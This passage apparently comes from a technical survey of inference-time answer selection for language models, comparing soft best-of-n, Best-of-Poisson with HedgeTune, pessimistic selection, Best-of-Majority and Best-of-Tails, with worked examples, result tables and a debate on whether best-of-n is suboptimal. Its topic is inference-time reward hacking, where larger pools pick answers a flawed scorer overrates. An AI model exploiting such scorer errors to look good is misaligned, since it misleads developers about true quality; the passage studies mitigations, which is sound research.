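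Unlike plain best-of-n, soft best-of-n depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a temperature that suits one reward model may be far too low for another. Aminian and colleagues avoid this problem by converting scores to quantiles first.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n has two settings to choose, the pool size and the temperature. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative with one, Best-of-Poisson. The system draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, and runs plain best-of-n with that many answers. The weight on score quantile u is then

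(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1))

Averaging the usual weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the random pool sizes gives a distribution that, for evenly spread scores, is almost the same as the limit that soft best-of-n approaches. When the two have the same average score, their KL divergences from the model's ordinary answers differ by at most 0.007 nats.

Best-of-Poisson is no safer than best-of-n when the top score is wrong, since it still returns the highest-scored answer in each pool. It gives answers at the very top of the score range a weight of μ + 1, the same as best-of-n with n equal to Best-of-Poisson's average pool size. So μ has to be chosen correctly, just as n does in best-of-n.

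HedgeTune finds that stopping point. It needs a set of answers with both selector scores and true quality, and it works in three steps:

1. Convert the scores to quantiles.
2. Write down how average true quality changes as the setting (n, μ or the temperature) changes.
3. Find the value at which that change is zero.

For best-of-n, the condition is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above the quantile e^(−1/n), which is about 0.94 for a pool of 16, and negative below it. Enlarging the pool shifts weight from answers below this quantile to answers above it, so the gain stops when the two groups are equally good on average. For soft best-of-n, the gain stops when score and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the system returns.

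The researchers tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy scores equal to true quality except in the top few percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. When only the top 5% were misleading, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true quality than plain best-of-n once the pool reached about 50 answers. The test favors soft best-of-n, because the researchers knew the true quality of every answer and had put all the scoring errors at the top.

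They also trained small proxies on preferences from a gold model, flipping 25% of the labels in some runs, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak quality without the later decline. When a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting ignored it and picked at random.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average quality has at most one peak as the setting changes. The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose answers are right if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 61% of the time with 3 answers, 7% with 30 and 63% with 1,000. It is safer to rely on the result of Gui and colleagues in the previous section, which ties the number of peaks to the shape of the calibration curve.

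### Pessimistic selection

The weights in soft best-of-n grow exponentially with the score, so an answer with an extreme score can still dominate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose weights that grow only in proportion to the score above a threshold. Their method, inference-time pessimism, has a penalty setting β:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold at which the average score above it, counting lower-scored answers as zero, equals β.
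3. Go through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its score above the threshold divided by the largest possible score above it.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one fresh answer if none is accepted.

With β = 0.2, the threshold for the pool of five is 0.506. Attempt E, which answers 17, is 0.444 above it, and the three correct attempts, which answer 42, are 0.462 above it in total. The method is therefore meant to return 17 about 44% of the time and 42 about 46% of the time, but it only approximates these chances in such a small pool.

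For scores between 0 and 1, the target distribution makes an answer at most 1/β + 1 times as likely as it is under the model, or 6 times at β = 0.2. Soft best-of-n at T = 0.2 can make an answer up to 148 times as likely in the worst case, when nearly all other answers score zero.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with plain best-of-n, using 8,192 answers per problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer. The tasks are GSM8K, MATH, and the math and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

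| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Pessimism beats plain best-of-n in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. It gains most clearly with OASST on GSM8K, where plain best-of-n does worse than a single answer. With Llama-RM, the reward model that helps most on MMLU and MATH, pessimism makes almost no difference. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept best-of-n at 8,192 answers, which may be well past its peak.

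### Dropping rare answers

Score errors can be largest on answers that the model rarely gives. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes answers that appear too rarely in the pool and returns the highest-scored remaining answer. If the rule keeps only final answers that appear at least twice, 42 is the only one left in the pool of five.

If the selector's average squared error over the model's ordinary answers is ε², its squared error on an answer that the model gives with probability p is at most ε²/p, because that answer contributes p times its own squared error to the average. With ε² = 0.001, the selector's error is at most 0.14 on an answer that the model gives 5% of the time, but it can be as large as a full point on an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 tries.

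Di and colleagues study systems that may submit k answers and succeed if any is right. Their guarantee applies to problems with one best answer. Once the pool is large compared with 1/p, where p is now the model's chance of giving that best answer, regret is at most proportional to

(selector's error on the best answer) + √(ε² / (p·k))

This limit doesn't grow with the pool, and they prove that no method can do better in general. They also prove that voting for the most common answer can fail even with perfect scores, if several wrong answers are each more common than the right one. For best-of-n, they prove that the worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(nε²/k) until it reaches a constant. In their experiments on math problems, Best-of-Majority outperformed both voting and best-of-n.

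The method needs answers that repeat, such as the final results of math problems. Two essays on the same prompt are almost never identical, so frequency is no guide to their quality.

### Reading the tail of the scores

Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, chooses between soft and pessimistic selection separately for each prompt. It looks at how crowded the scores are near the maximum of 1:

1. Draw n answers and take the top √n scores.
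2. Take the highest score outside this group and divide its distance from 1 by the distance of each score in the group. Average the logarithms of these ratios. The result, κ, is large when the top scores are close to 1.
3. Compute α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ across prompts.
4. Pick an answer at random with weight [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α−1)), where r is its score and λ sets the overall strictness.

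When α is close to 1, the weights are those of soft best-of-n. At α = 2 they increase linearly with the score, as in pessimistic selection. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy tail", meaning that many scores are near the maximum. In earlier sections the term meant rare extreme errors.

One argument for relying less on the top score is that when many answers score near the maximum, strict selection gains little and the risk of choosing an overrated answer matters more. When few do, strict selection is needed to find them. The theoretical support is a comparison of upper limits on regret for strict and less strict selection. A lower upper limit doesn't prove that a rule does better in practice, so the argument depends heavily on the experiments.

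Those experiments tested three answering models on three math and multiple-choice tests, and a fourth model on a set of general instructions, with pools of up to 1,024 candidates. As the pools grew, accuracy under plain and soft best-of-n rose and then fell. Linear weighting avoided the fall but leveled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than linear weighting and stayed near that peak. Hsu and colleagues present these results as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

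In the pool of five, κ is about 1.0, almost entirely because of attempt E's score of 0.95. With λ = 0.2 and κ₀ = 0.1, the rule returns 42 about 57% of the time and 17 about 26%. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ is unreliable with fewer than 50 answers. A more basic doubt is that κ depends only on the scores, and in the audit of 65 pairs, the spread of the highest scores did not predict where large pools did harm.

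### When the lone high score is right

Now suppose that 42 is a common mistake and the correct answer is 17, with the same five attempts and scores as before. The table shows how often each rule returns each answer.

| Rule | Returns 42 | Returns 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-n | 0% | 100% |
| Average of two reward models | 100% | 0% |
| Best-of-Majority, at least two appearances | 100% | 0% |
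| Soft best-of-n, T = 0.2 | 38% | 53% |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.2 | 46% | 44% |
| Best-of-Tails | 57% | 26% |

If the lone high-scoring answer is instead correct, plain best-of-n always picks it, while averaging and Best-of-Majority always discard it. None of these rules can adapt, because the scores and frequencies are the same whether that answer is right or wrong. Which rule is better depends on how often a lone high-scoring answer is right, and a developer can learn that only from problems with known answers.

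The three random rules fall in between. For any one pool, the expected quality of a random choice is a weighted average of the answers' qualities, so it can't beat always choosing the answer that is more likely to be right. Random selection protects a developer who doesn't know which answer that is.

This matters most on hard problems. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time, a pool of five contains it in 23% of cases. In 90% of those pools it appears only once, so a rule that requires two appearances would discard it. A larger pool avoids this problem, which is why the guarantee for Best-of-Majority requires one.

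### The dispute over whether best-of-n is suboptimal

Huang and colleagues argue that plain best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best pool size. They measure the selector by its average squared error on the model's ordinary answers, ε², and use coverage, C, to describe how hard good answers are to find. If a perfect system would always return one particular answer, and the model gives that answer 5% of the time, C is 20.

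They first prove that on some problems, no selection rule can have a regret much below √(Cε²). For best-of-n, they find an upper limit with two parts:

- One part is proportional to C/n, ignoring logarithms. It shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer.
- The other part, √(nε²), grows with the pool. Best-of-n returns any given answer at most n times as often as the model does, so the average squared error among the returned answers is at most nε².

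With the best pool size, best-of-n has a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3). If Cε² is 0.001, that is about 0.1, compared with 0.03 for the best achievable, ignoring constants and logarithms. For every pool size, there is provably a problem on which best-of-n does this badly. Pessimistic selection with the right β matches the best achievable regret, and the bound on its regret doesn't get worse as the pool grows.

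However, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. All the tasks in their table are of this kind, which they suggest is why pessimism gained so little. They expect a clearer advantage on finer measures, such as the correctness of each step in a proof.

The reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, is by Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, a co-author of the 2025 paper. They object that rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not which answer is chosen. They replace squared error with pairwise error, the share of random pairs of answers that the selector and true quality rank differently, with half weight for pairs tied in only one of the two rankings. They also replace average quality with the win rate, the chance that the returned answer is better than a random answer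 from the same model.

With these measures, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with the right pool size is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n returns no answer more than n times as often as the model does, so the pairwise error among returned answers is at most n times the ordinary pairwise error. Every rule has a similar loss on some problem. Sriraman and Block also show that pessimistic selection's win-rate regret can be arbitrarily many times larger than a simpler rule's.

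That simpler rule is to draw n answers and pick one at random from the top n/M by score. It returns no answer more than about M times as often as the model produces it, and unlike with best-of-n, this limit stays the same as the pool grows. With M = 20 and a large pool, the returned answer is at the 97.5th percentile of scores on average, compared with the 95th for best-of-20, which has the same limit. For the same pool, the rule takes almost no more computation than best-of-n. A developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where protection against a decline in large pools isn't needed.

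They also acknowledge a limit of their own measure. One of their propositions proves that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small regret in average quality. An example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are worth 1 and the rest are worth between 0 and 0.01. A selector orders the rest perfectly but gives the excellent answers the lowest scores, so it gets only 2% of pairs wrong. With a pool of 100:

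| Selector | Win rate | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99% | 0.64 |
| Ranks the excellent 1% last | 98% | 0.01 |

The win rate falls by only one point, because the selector still returns an answer better than nearly all the others, but the average quality falls almost to zero. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the size of a difference in quality is meaningful. Win rate is the natural measure if only the order of the answers is meaningful, but it leaves out most of the loss if a good answer is worth a hundred ordinary ones. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and the two papers' conclusions do too.

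### What each measure of error implies for the top of the pool

Squared error and pairwise error are averages over ordinary answers, so neither shows whether the mistakes are at the top of the ranking. The guarantees therefore have to allow for the worst case, in which all the mistakes are at the top.

Suppose the selector that overrates one answer in 1,000 gives those answers a score of 1 when they are worth 0, and scores all other answers correctly. Its squared error is 0.001 and its pairwise error is 0.002, so it looks excellent on both measures. The table compares how often best-of-n returns a flawed answer with the limits that the two measures imply for the error among returned answers.

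| Pool size | Flawed answer returned | Limit from squared error, √(nε²) | Limit from pairwise error, n × error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0 | 2.0 (no limit) |

The limit from pairwise error is closer to the truth in small pools, but both limits are useless by 1,000 answers, and for most real selectors well before that. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 put about a third of untied pairs in the wrong order, and with an error that large the pairwise limit exceeds 1 in a pool of four. These limits explain why large pools are risky, but a developer can't use them to work out how large a pool a particular selector can handle.

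Aminian and colleagues use a version of squared error that gives more weight to larger errors as the temperature falls and selection becomes stricter. For the same flawed selector, it is 0.001 at a very high temperature, 0.03 at T = 0.2, 0.65 at T = 0.05, and approaches 1 as soft best-of-n approaches plain best-of-n. Unlike the other two measures, it accounts for a rare but severe mistake mattering more under stricter selection. But it treats an excellent answer with a score of 0 the same as a worthless answer with a score of 1, even though only the worthless one can be returned by mistake.
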